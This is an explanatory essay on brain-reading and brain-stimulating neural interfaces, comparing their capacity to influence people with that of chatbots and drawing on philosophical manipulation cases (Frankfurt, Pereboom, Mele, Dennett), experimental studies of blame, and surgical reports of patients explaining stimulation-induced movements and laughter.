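# Neural interfaces that read the brain and interfaces that write to it: how each can influence a person

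## What reading from and writing to a brain involve

A neural interface is a device that exchanges signals with the nervous system. Read-out interfaces record brain activity and turn it into something a computer can use, such as the movement of a cursor or a typed sentence. These are the devices that make the news, mostly under the name brain-computer interface. Write-in interfaces use electricity, magnetic fields or ultrasound to change neural activity, and so cause a movement, a sensation or a shift of mood. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on the website of MIT's computing college, divides the field the same way and adds an emerging class of implants that do both.

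Both kinds of interface use artificial intelligence. In a read-out interface, a machine-learning model decodes what the person is trying to do. In some write-in interfaces, an algorithm sets the timing and strength of the next pulse. A chatbot's user, by comparison, reads its words and makes up her own mind. AI that stimulates the brain may differ in kind from AI whose outputs a person reads and judges, or it may only do more directly what words and pictures already do. The answer depends largely on what the hardware can do.

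### How an electrode records

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second in which the voltage across its membrane reverses. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre (the axon) to other cells. It also slightly changes the voltage in the fluid around the cell, which an electrode can detect if its tip is close enough. The electrode usually picks up spikes from several cells, and software can often separate them afterwards because each cell's spike has a different shape when recorded at the tip. Farther away, individual spikes are lost in the background, and the electrode registers only the field potential, a slower rise and fall in voltage that large numbers of cells produce together.

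How much detail an electrode captures depends on where it sits. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a resolution of 10 to 100 micrometres for needle-like arrays inside the cortex, fine enough to record single neurons. Electrodes on the brain's surface record field potentials at a resolution of millimetres, and scalp electrodes have a resolution of centimetres. To implant the needles, a surgeon has to open the skull, and the injured tissue forms a scar that insulates the electrodes and weakens the signal.

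Until recently, reports on how long such implants last tended to describe one or two patients. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) summarises a study, published in *Nature Medicine* on 26 November 2026, that pooled two decades of trials by BrainGate, a research network that implants arrays in people with paralysis. The study covers 14 participants, 20 arrays of 96 electrodes each and 2,289 recording sessions. On average, the arrays picked up single neurons on 35.6% of their electrodes, and that share fell by only 7 percentage points over recording periods of up to 7.3 years. But three arrays lost much of their signal within the first year. The researchers belong to BrainGate, and they had no comparison group.

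Some companies want to avoid placing electrodes in brain tissue. Ultrasound can track blood flow, which rises where neurons are active, according to an Il Sole 24 Ore report on Merge Labs, a start-up that OpenAI has funded. This gives an estimate of which areas are active but doesn't measure the firing of neurons directly. Merge therefore wants to add proteins that fuse with neurons and make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*.

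### What a decoder does

A decoder is the algorithm that maps recorded neural activity to an intended movement, word or state. A decoder for moving a cursor can be very simple. In the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, many neurons fire faster when a person intends to move in one direction and slower for the opposite direction. In each short time window, the software counts the spikes on every electrode, puts the counts in a list, x, and computes the cursor's velocity as v = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights, one for each pairing of an electrode with a direction, and b is a constant. To find the weights, researchers can ask the participant to imagine following a cursor that moves by itself, then fit W so that the computed velocities match those of the cursor on the screen.

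Decoding doesn't require understanding the neural code. The weights only need to capture a regularity, and a small sample of cells is enough. In the BrainGate data, decoding quality rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each extra electrode added less than the one before. A good decoder can also make up for failing hardware. In 2024, several threads of electrodes slipped out of the brain of Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, and he lost control of his cursor. Neuralink restored his control by changing the algorithm, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026).

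Decoding speech takes a bigger model. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a system that Willett and colleagues published in 2023 for a person who could no longer speak intelligibly. It records 192 channels and counts spikes in 50-millisecond steps. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, turns the counts into scores for phonemes, the sounds that make up words. A language model then picks the sentence that best fits the scores. The system decoded 62 words per minute with 23.8% of the words wrong, compared with 10 to 15 words per minute for most existing communication aids.

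The essay compares this kind of decoder to repairing a broken wire between intention and action, because it takes its signal from areas that send commands to the muscles and doesn't read private thought. The comparison is fair about the source of the signal, but the decoder also uses a language model. When the phoneme scores are unclear, the model relies on what English speakers usually write, so some of the words on the screen come more from those patterns than from the patient. A read-out interface can therefore influence a person too, or at least what other people think she said, although she can see the sentence and object to it.

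### How a current makes a neuron fire

The inside of a resting neuron is some tens of millivolts more negative than the fluid outside. When this difference shrinks past a threshold, proteins in the membrane called channels open and let sodium ions in, the voltage reverses, and a spike begins. Signals from other neurons normally shrink the difference, but an electrode can do so too. A brief pulse of negative current makes the fluid just outside the membrane more negative, which shrinks the difference and opens the channels. The resulting spike has no feature that marks it as artificial, and it sets off the same chemical release at the far end of the axon as any other.

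The current spreads, which makes stimulation imprecise. As a rule of thumb, the current needed to fire a cell grows with the square of the cell's distance from the electrode: I = kr², where k varies from cell to cell. Quadrupling the current doubles its reach, and a sphere of twice the radius holds eight times as much tissue. Axons also fire more readily than cell bodies, so a pulse can fire a neuron whose body is far from the electrode because its axon passes near the tip, yet miss a cell that sits closer.

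A stimulating pulse makes all the cells it activates fire almost at once, which rarely happens in a brain naturally. Two neighbouring neurons in the motor cortex may favour different directions of movement, so that one fires faster while the other slows down. A pulse drives both together, along with inhibitory cells that normally quiet their neighbours. Recording has a similar problem, since one electrode often picks up several cells, but software can separate their signals later. Software cannot undo the mixing caused by stimulation, because it happens in the tissue itself.

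Writing also requires more knowledge than reading. A decoder can work from a correlation between brain activity and what it decodes, but a device meant to convey one particular thought would have to activate the cells that carry it in that person, in the right order, without activating others, which nobody can do today. According to R&D World, a trade publication, the best read systems decode speech or intended movement, while write systems "evoke simple perceptions or nudge learning". Its most impressive example is a memory implant that researchers at the University of Southern California and Wake Forest tested in epilepsy patients, whose recall improved by about 37% over baseline, though only on specific memory tasks.

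Light may eventually allow interfaces to target nerve cells more selectively than electric current does. Karl Deisseroth shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on optogenetics, which uses genetic modification to make chosen nerve cells switch on or off in response to light. He said that brain-computer interfaces still run mostly on electricity and that versions using light would probably take some time to build, according to Inside BCI's *Nobel laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces will take a little* (2026).

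Stimulation can have strong effects even when it is crude. Tremors and seizures involve large numbers of cells, and a device that acts on many of them at once can change a tremor or seizure. Deep brain stimulation (DBS), which delivers pulses through electrodes in structures far below the cortex, relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease in this way, and it can change mood as a side effect. A stimulator cannot put a sentence into someone's head, but changing how a person feels while considering a sentence requires much less precision.

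### Open and closed loops

BrainGate's arrays are read-out interfaces, while the vagus nerve stimulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2021 for people with a weakened arm after a stroke is a write-in interface. Interfaces can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop stimulator, such as conventional DBS, uses settings that a clinician has fixed in advance. In a closed loop, recorded activity determines the next stimulation or feedback with no human decision in between. For example, the RNS System, an FDA-approved implant for epilepsy, monitors the surface of the brain for the pattern that precedes or begins a seizure and then sends brief pulses to the place where the seizure starts.

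Lu and Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, describe a cycle in which sensors record a signal and an algorithm extracts a biomarker from it. A biomarker is a measurable signal that tracks a symptom. A controller compares the biomarker with a target and sets the stimulation accordingly, and the cycle starts again. For the epilepsy implant, one pass takes roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds, so neither a patient nor a doctor could review a pulse in that time.

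These loops seem to use less AI than one might expect, at least in implants with solid clinical evidence. Among the devices that Lu and Miao compare, the epilepsy implant stimulates when a signal crosses a threshold, and adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease, which adjusts itself to a biomarker, uses a pair of thresholds. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* names reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, as one of the dominant approaches in adaptive stimulation, but controllers that learn are still largely limited to research. The AI in chatbots is therefore already far more sophisticated than the software that stimulates people's brains.

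### The devices in December 2026

No implanted brain-computer interface has FDA approval for general use, so patients can get one only through a trial. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, quotes Will Biederman, founder of Neuralink's rival Bridge Neurotech, as saying that "only around one hundred" people have ever had one. Neuralink accounts for more than 30 of them. On 25 November it announced that the FDA had cleared the start of LINK, which it describes as the first US pivotal trial of such an implant. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study on which an application to sell a device rests. LINK will enrol people with the motor neuron disease ALS and will look at independence in daily life and long-term safety, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The device remains investigational, and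 the announcement gave no number of participants, as Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Synchron, whose implant reaches the brain through a vein, has paused trials of its second model because of a faulty cable. Stimulators are much further along. Besides the vagus nerve and epilepsy devices, the FDA has approved DBS and a closed-loop spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain. Projects that aim to read and write with one system are the least advanced. Merge Labs has raised $252 million and plans to start with reading, and its co-founder Mikhail Shapiro says only that ultrasound could potentially modulate brain activity as well. According to Core Memory, most of the technology the company needs does not exist in usable form. Subsense, which wants to read and write using nanoparticles inhaled through the nose, displayed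 a headset in September that did not work, as International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* noted. Bridge Neurotech intends only to read, using ultrasound through the skull, and is enrolling volunteers for its first human study.

AI companies already have a stake in interfaces that read the brain. OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that high-bandwidth interfaces will benefit from AI that can interpret intent from "limited and noisy signals". Neuralink is testing an agent based on the chatbot Grok, which a user summons by thinking "Hey Neuralink", according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. The implant carries the request out of the brain, but the agent's reply reaches the user through the eyes or ears, as any other message would.

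### Four questions about influence

*Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that the gravest long-term danger comes from closed-loop systems that decode a person's emotional state and stimulate the brain in response. It claims that no practical obstacles stand between steadying a patient's mood and "nudging" her. That is an overstatement, because nudging her would require electrodes in the right place and a biomarker that tracks mood in her particular brain, and Lu and Miao class the closed-loop work on depression as single-patient and early pilot studies. The worry does not depend on the timetable, though. If the engineering worked, what would make it worse than a persuasive message on a screen?

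Some philosophers object to direct influence on the brain because it bypasses the senses, while others deny that this matters. A more practical approach is to ask what the affected person can do about the influence.

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer knows that she is reading something, but a person may not notice that her brain is being stimulated. The stimulation may be below the perceptual threshold, the lowest strength at which she can tell that it is happening.

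Identifying the source of an influence is harder than noticing it. A person with a stimulator may notice that she is cheerful but have no way of telling whether a pulse or good news was the cause. The source of a text can be unclear too, since a reader may not know that a machine wrote it or who paid for it.

A closed-loop interface that completes its cycle in half a second gives a person no time to weigh its influence before it takes effect, whereas she can check a claim in written advice or ask a friend before acting on it.

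A person can end a chat by closing the window. To stop an implant, she may be able to use a switch, or she may have to book an appointment with the clinic that programs it.

These questions are useful because they apply equally to an electrode, an advertisement or a chatbot. They also connect with an account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom the essay cites, in which manipulation occurs when one party exploits an informational advantage that the other cannot detect or resist. On this account, a stimulator may manipulate a patient less than a well-disguised advertisement does if she knows what the stimulator does, feels it working and can switch it off.

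### Two ways to reject an input

"She can always reject it" has two meanings, and arguments about neural interfaces often slide from one to the other.

Rejecting an input can mean not believing it or acting on it, as when a reader decides that a chatbot's medical advice is nonsense. A milder form is discounting, or giving an input less weight because of where it came from. Rejecting an input can also mean not undergoing it, as when a person never opens the chat or switches off an implant.

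Text usually affects what people feel and what they believe together, though an insult can sting a person who thinks it false. Brain stimulation can produce a feeling without the matching belief. For example, a person with electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch can feel a tap on a finger that nothing has touched. If she knows the device caused it, she doesn't believe that anything touched her, but she still feels the tap. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal.

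A person who feels a tap produced by stimulation can deny that anything touched her, but a lifted mood gives her no claim about the world to deny. If she knows that the device lifted her mood, she can distrust the judgements she makes in that mood and, for example, put off signing a contract until she has slept on it. But she has to do this while her mood is still altered, and if the stimulation has made her more confident, she may see no need to. She could avoid this problem only by not undergoing the stimulation.

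That refusal may harm the patient. If she turns off the device that controls her tremor, the tremor returns, so she has strong reasons never to turn it off even though she can. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, lists the loss of functions that participants may have come to depend on among the harms reported in published studies, and treats stimulation as an exposure in addition to the implant itself.

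## Thought experiments about a neurosurgeon who controls a person's choices

Philosophers usually imagine a write-in interface that works perfectly. In their thought experiments, a scientist changes someone's brain to make him choose whatever the scientist wants, and the victim notices nothing. These cases come from the debate about free will, so philosophers use them to ask whether the victim is morally responsible for what he does, which is a narrower question than whether the scientist wrongs him or whether he could have refused. But philosophers can change one feature of a thought experiment at a time, which real devices rarely allow. For example, they can vary whether the scientist intends the result or whether the victim's own reasoning still affects his choice.

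### Black and Jones

Until the late 1960s, most philosophers thought it obvious that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, named this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false. He began with a case in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible for the act. But if he acts because of his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even if he would have given in to it.

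A critic could answer that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changed the example. A man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and intervenes only if he sees that Jones is going to decide differently. He would then make sure that Jones decides and acts as Black wishes, whether by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that it would be unreasonable to excuse him, because everything happened just as it would have without Black.

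Black monitors Jones and acts only on a trigger. Frankfurt suggests that the trigger could be a facial twitch that Jones has always shown when about to choose one option and never when about to choose the other. He adds that a programmed machine could take Black's place. The machine would form a closed loop like the epilepsy implant's, but it would monitor for a decision instead of a seizure.

Frankfurt replaces the old principle with the claim that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. Responsibility then depends on what actually produced the act, so an override that is never used does not reduce it. The override may still be objectionable, because Jones has lost the power to refuse and would probably mind if he found out, even though the choice he made was his own.

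*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common response known as the flicker of freedom. According to this response, Black's device relies on a prior sign that Jones could have either given or withheld, so he still has a slight alternative. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet turned the point into a dilemma, which Caruso sets out in *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, the example assumes that prior causes settle the decision, and anyone who thinks that such causes rule out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still decide otherwise after the sign has appeared.

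Derk Pereboom, the philosopher whose book Caruso summarises, designed a case to avoid the dilemma. Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He can refrain only if he first pays a certain amount of attention to the moral reasons against it, though he could pay that much attention and still decide to cheat. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist has implanted a device that would detect this level of attention and then stimulate his brain so that he chooses to cheat. Joe never becomes that attentive, and he cheats without the device acting. His lack of attention at any given moment did not force his decision, since he could have become attentive a moment later. He did have an alternative, because becoming attentive would have triggered the device and so relieved him of blame. But Pereboom argues that this alternative cannot explain why Joe is to blame, because Joe had no idea that becoming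 attentive would have this effect.

The device does this by producing false alarms, since it would also fire if Joe were attentive but going to cheat anyway. Any real detector that must never miss a decision would probably produce false alarms too.

Philosophers still disagree about what the case shows. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues on other grounds that free will is compatible with determinism. It calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad one and holds that his stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense principle. Others accept Frankfurt's point but deny that it shows responsibility to be compatible with determinism. Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) showed that this position is open, and Pereboom holds a version of it. He thinks responsibility depends on what caused the act, not on whether the person had alternatives.

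### Professor Plum in four cases

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people could be free and responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. Pereboom's four-case argument against compatibilism concerns responsibility in a demanding sense, in which a wrongdoer deserves blame simply for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not the blame does any good.

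In each case, Professor Plum decides to murder White for his own advantage. Pereboom makes sure that Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for free action. The murder fits his character, because he is often selfish. He wants to kill White, and he also wants to be moved by that desire. The desire isn't irresistible, and he would have decided differently if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can also act on moral reasons, and he usually does so when his selfish reasons are weak. Only the causes of his reasoning change from case to case:

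1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with a radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and they know that he will then decide to kill her. Without the button, he would not have done so.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that his reasoning would often be selfish, with the intended result that he now decides to kill White.
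3. Plum's community trained him to reason this way before he was old enough to prevent or change the training.
4. Plum grew up in normal circumstances in a universe where determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature lead to the same reasoning and the same decision.

Pereboom's argument starts from the judgment that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. If Plum isn't responsible in one case, he isn't responsible in the next unless some difference between the two could explain the change, and Pereboom finds no such difference. He argues that it would be arbitrary to hold Plum responsible in the second case because the interference happened decades earlier instead of seconds earlier. Nobody intends the murder in the fourth case, but he argues that this doesn't matter either, since Plum would still not be responsible in the first case if a machine that had come together by chance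 had altered his brain. In all four cases, factors beyond Plum's control cause his decision, and Pereboom concludes that this is why Plum isn't responsible.

On Pereboom's view, acting on the brain makes no special difference to what a person deserves. The button in the first case excuses Plum for the same reason that his upbringing does in the third. A compatibilist who wants to excuse Plum in the first case but blame him in the fourth has to find a relevant difference somewhere between the two. The candidates are the same features that might make a brain stimulator a worse way to influence someone than a speech.

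### Implanted values and a designed life

Whether a person is autonomous may depend on how she came to have her values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two gifted professors. Ann works extremely hard because, over the years, she has come to care about her work above almost everything else. Beth has other interests and works less. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly replace her values with ones like Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, like Ann, does what she most values. Mele argues that Beth is still less autonomous, because the new values bypassed her capacity to examine, accept or resist them. If he is right, no one could tell from Beth's current state of mind alone whether she is autonomous, because the answer depends partly on her history.

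Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), involves no brainwashing. In a deterministic universe, a goddess, Diana, assembles a fertilised egg because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do one particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up like anyone else, reasons well, and does what Diana wanted because he judges it best. The first premise is that Ernie isn't free or responsible, given how his life began. The second is that his beginning doesn't differ in any important way from that of any other fertilised egg in such a universe. If both are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible. Mele takes no side on whether compatibilism is true.

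Beth's case may disturb people more than Ernie's because the brainwashers overwrote values she already had, while Ernie only ever had the values Diana gave him. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) writes that, in his view, stories like Ernie's do not make the agent seem unfree, because Diana creates all his mental states without replacing any. An adult with an implant is in Beth's position, since she and the people who know her can compare what she wants now with what she wanted before.

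### Replies to the four cases

Michael McKenna accepts that Pereboom's cases are alike in the relevant respects but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that it isn't clear at the outset that an ordinary person in a deterministic universe lacks responsibility, so if nothing relevant changes between the cases, it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in the first case either. Pereboom replies that McKenna has closed the inquiry too early. Someone undecided about ordinary determinism should remain open to new considerations, and the story of the button may change her mind. He also concedes, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, that a compatibilist who doesn't share his intuitions about the cases is not irrational.

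In a passage that Sripada quotes, Frankfurt distinguishes a "Devil/neurologist" who keeps intruding in a person's mind from one who gives the person a stable character and then mostly leaves it alone. He thinks the intrusion makes the first person unfree, but he sees no reason to deny that the second may act freely and be responsible. A compatibilist can say this without excusing the neurologist, since several people can be to blame for one act.

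Others deny that Plum does anything in the first case. This objection is strongest against a version in which the neuroscientists steer his brain from moment to moment, because he may then no longer be an agent. Pereboom lists several philosophers who have doubted Plum's agency, including Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*. Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* extends the doubt to direct manipulation in general. He argues that the manipulator's activity changes the kind of process that leads to the act, so the act no longer counts as an exercise of the victim's own agency.

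Pereboom has the neuroscientists press the button only once to answer the doubt about whether Plum is still an agent. Brief outside influences often affect people's conduct without ending their agency. For example, people tend to behave worse after disappointing news and judge others more harshly when a room smells bad. The button similarly makes Plum more selfish for a while and leaves him to reason from there, so Pereboom argues that Plum remains an agent too.

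John Martin Fischer raised a subtler objection, based on the account of moral responsibility he developed with Mark Ravizza. The account requires that the process behind an act respond to reasons and be the agent's own. An agent makes the process her own by reflecting on herself as an agent and coming to see it as hers. Fischer argues that Plum fails the ownership requirement in the first case but could meet it in the second, where the interference ended at the start of his life. Pereboom replies that someone who behaves generously after good news still owns the reasoning behind her generosity, so it is hard to say that brief interference made Plum lose ownership of his.

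To show that the push isn't irresistible, Pereboom supposes that the neuroscientists calculate how much selfishness they need, 15 invented units, and add exactly that much. If Plum had just received a pay rise, he would have needed 16 units, and the same push would have failed. Eddy Nahmias, another philosopher, objected that people who hear the story assume the neuroscientists would then have increased the dose. They picture a manipulator who monitors the result and adjusts, as Black does, and that may be why they excuse Plum. Pereboom then stipulates that the equipment can't deliver more than 15 units. This removes the adjustment from the story, but a closed-loop device could be built to adjust, and it would have given a more generous Plum a stronger push.

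The comparison with a smell is the best reason in this debate for thinking that stimulation does nothing new to a person's reasoning. But the button is used to make a particular man reach a particular decision, whereas nobody chose the smell's strength for that purpose. Pereboom thinks this difference doesn't affect Plum's responsibility, though ordinary people seem to disagree.

### What people say about manipulated agents

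Sripada tested ordinary people's judgments about free will with a story about a man named Bill, who kills a Mrs. White after calm deliberation and fully endorses what he has done. Half of 240 participants read that a Dr. Z had secretly raised Bill from infancy to want her dead. The other half read that Dr. Z had planned to do this, but another family adopted Bill, who came to hate Mrs. White by chance. In the second group, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% in the first.

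To find out why, Sripada looked at participants' ratings of whether Bill acted on distorted information and whether the killing went against who he really was deep down. Participants who thought so were much more likely to call him unfree, and the two ratings accounted for 82% of the difference between the groups. In a second study, 120 people read the story of Dr. Z's scheme with an added paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about Mrs. White and was not driven by an irresistible impulse. This time, 66% judged that he acted of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people react to damage in the victim's mind and don't much care that someone else shaped his desires.

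His conclusion is stronger than his evidence. The ratings of damage are themselves opinions, so a participant may have decided first that Bill wasn't free and then inferred that something must be wrong with him. *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Björnsson's reply to Sripada, also cites Rose and colleagues (2011), who criticised Sripada's use of the same kind of statistical model in related work. Even with the extra paragraph, participants credited the manipulated Bill with free will less often than the Bill whom Dr. Z left alone.

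Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating Morality*, tested whether a manipulator's intention affects how much people blame the person manipulated. Their participants read about a government that destroys its country's food supplies, either by accident or to provoke hungry workers into raiding a village. In both versions, the workers raid the village and kill people, face the same hunger, and know nothing of the government's plans. The 78 participants blamed the workers less when the government had intended the raid. Their average agreement that the workers deserved blame was 4.35 in that version and 5.32 in the accidental one, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. In a later study with 300 people and four different stories, the averages were 4.20 and 5.15.

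A sharper test kept the government's plan the same and varied only whether the workers attacked the intended village or another one. The 334 participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89 against 4.27), but blamed the government almost equally in both cases. So participants weren't merely shifting a fixed amount of blame from one party to the other. In another study, the belief that the third party had made the agents act explained about two thirds of the drop in blame, while judgments of how wrongly the third party had behaved did not reliably explain any of it.

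Neither set of stories involves changing a brain directly, since Dr. Z raises a child and the government causes a famine. A manipulator's intention therefore lowers the manipulated person's blame even without a neural route, and some evidence suggests that it also matters when the route is neural. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) describes a study by Adam Feltz (2013) in which participants excused a person less when a brain tumour had changed him than when a deliberate manipulator had. Feltz also presented Pereboom's four cases and found that people gave all four significantly different ratings, so they see differences where Pereboom sees none. This doesn't refute Pereboom, because people can be wrong about what matters, but it weakens an argument that starts from intuitions.

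Murray and Lombrozo tried to separate the features that these stories bundle together. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he knocks over a table and kills a man, as the tourist had planned. In the matching version, a pigeon drops a nut. Over seven experiments, the researchers varied whether the first cause was an agent, whether it acted intentionally, whether it foresaw and wanted the outcome, and whether it changed the second person's surroundings or bypassed his mind. They report that bypassing lowered the second person's responsibility the most.

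These studies suggest that a manipulator's intention matters to people but that skipping the victim's reasoning matters more. Neither finding identifies the brain as the point where influence becomes unacceptable. Murray and Lombrozo's examples of bypassing reasoning include a drug and a subliminal signal, which enters through the senses. By that standard, a device that stimulates the brain so that a person feels a faint touch may threaten her responsibility less than a hidden message in a film would. The experiments also measure only how much people blame the victim, not how wrong they think the manipulation is. Someone who excuses the victim less may still condemn the manipulator just as strongly.

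### A surgeon who only says he is in control

In all the stories so far, someone has control, or stands ready to take it, and the victim doesn't know. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reversed this with a story in which a neurosurgeon implants a device that only treats a patient's disorder. As she leaves, he falsely tells her that it also controls all her decisions and that her feeling of free will is now an illusion. She believes him, stops holding herself responsible, becomes careless and self-indulgent, and ends up in trouble with the law. Dennett's point is that the surgeon did with words much of what he claimed to have done with the device. He aimed the story at scientists who tell the public that free will is an illusion.

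Pereboom's work on deliberation helps explain why the lie harms Dennett's patient. He argues that a person can believe that earlier causes determine everything she does and still deliberate rationally, as long as she is not already certain what she will do and believes that her deliberation makes a difference. That is, she must believe that if she judged one option best, she would normally take it for that reason. Dennett's patient seems to have lost this belief, because she takes "he controls my decisions" to mean that her own thinking makes no difference. Murray and Lombrozo mention earlier research suggesting that many people make the same mistake about determinism, and see it as a threat to free will only when they confuse it with bypassing.

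The patient would recover much of what she lost if the surgeon admitted the lie. A warning would help Plum less because, like the patient whose mood a stimulator has lifted, he would have to weigh it in the state the button had put him in. A false claim of control and actual control therefore need different remedies. Doctors have also seen real patients make the opposite mistake to the deceived patient's, explaining a movement caused by an electric current as their own choice.

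## Patients who explained electrically caused acts and feelings as their own

Surgeons sometimes keep a patient awake during brain surgery. Before they remove a tumour or the tissue that starts her seizures, they pass small currents through the surrounding areas. If a current moves her hand or stops her speech, they know to spare that area. They also ask her what she felt, so their records show how people explain things that an electrode made them do.

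Wilder Penfield, founder of the Montreal Neurological Institute, stimulated the brains of hundreds of patients and combined the results into maps of the cortex, according to the neuroscientist Kieran Fox's *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), Penfield wrote that when he made a patient's hand move by stimulating the motor cortex, he often asked the patient about it. Patients always told him that they hadn't done it and that he had. When the current made a patient utter a sound, the patient said that Penfield had pulled it out of him.

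In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), the Yale physiologist José Delgado described a patient who thought he had chosen to make movements that were caused by electrical stimulation. When Delgado stimulated the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres that connects the cortex with deeper structures, the man slowly turned his head and body to one side as if looking for something. When Delgado asked what he was doing, the man always gave a sensible reason, such as that he was looking for his slippers, had heard a noise or felt restless.

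The two men stimulated different parts of the brain and produced different kinds of movement. A current in the motor cortex usually causes a crude, purposeless movement, whereas Delgado's patient did something that people often do for a reason. Delgado's question also assumed that the patient was doing something. Later studies make it easier to tell which of these differences matters.

### Laughter and its supposed causes

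In 1998, the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and his colleagues published a short report in *Nature* about a 16-year-old girl with severe epilepsy, whom they called AK. According to *The secrets of mirth control* (Singh, 1999), they stimulated 85 sites on her brain. At sites within an area the size of a postage stamp, near the top of the head on the left, the current made her smile. A stronger current made her giggle, and an even stronger one made her laugh loudly. She also felt amused. Each time, Fried asked what was making her laugh, and she named whatever she was looking at, even the wall. She told the surgeons, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

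AK was amused, as she said, but she was mistaken about the cause. Fried did assume in his question that something was making her laugh, and she was giggling when she answered, so she may have been joking rather than giving a considered view. However, her explanation changed with her surroundings while the electrode stayed in place, as one would expect if the amusement came first and she then looked for a reason for it.

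A 55-year-old woman with epilepsy was less sure of the cause. Fernández-Baca Vaca, Lüders and colleagues (2011), in *Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation*, report that electrical stimulation of her left frontal lobe made her laugh six times over two days, sometimes so infectiously that the doctors and technicians joined in. She made comments such as "you guys are making me laugh" and "that was really funny". When asked what was funny, she couldn't say, though it felt "as if somebody was joking with me about something". Like AK, she attributed her laughter to other people, but she didn't make up a joke to explain it.

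In *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation*, Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues (2006) describe a patient who smiled and laughed without feeling amused when they stimulated the right cingulate gyrus, a fold on the inner surface of the brain. According to Discover's *In a New Experiment, Scientists Used Jolts of Electricity*, patients in earlier experiments usually described such laughter as purely motor. "Their body has laughed, but there's no content to it," the researcher Bijanki told the magazine. Her own patient, by contrast, said she was so happy she could cry. Patients can tell that something is odd when they laugh without amusement, a clue they lack when they also feel amused.

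### Wanting to move and moving unawares

In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients who were having brain tumours removed under local anaesthetic. Stimulating the lower part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move, but none of them did. On the right side, the current gave them a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot, and on the left side it made them want to move their lips and talk. According to Discover's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move*, a researcher asked a 76-year-old man, "Did you move?" He replied, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." With stronger currents, patients believed that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity.

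The other region was the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Stimulating it did move the patients' mouths and limbs, but they "firmly denied that they had moved". Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, describes a man who bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm. When the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no.

Yong's title overstates what the experiment showed. All the patients stimulated in the parietal cortex used words such as "will", "desire" or "wanting to" without prompting, which is good evidence that the desire felt like theirs. But they may still have believed that the current caused it, just as someone can feel hungry and know that a drug is the reason. Delgado's patient was mistaken about the cause, but the quotations from Desmurget's patients show only what they felt.

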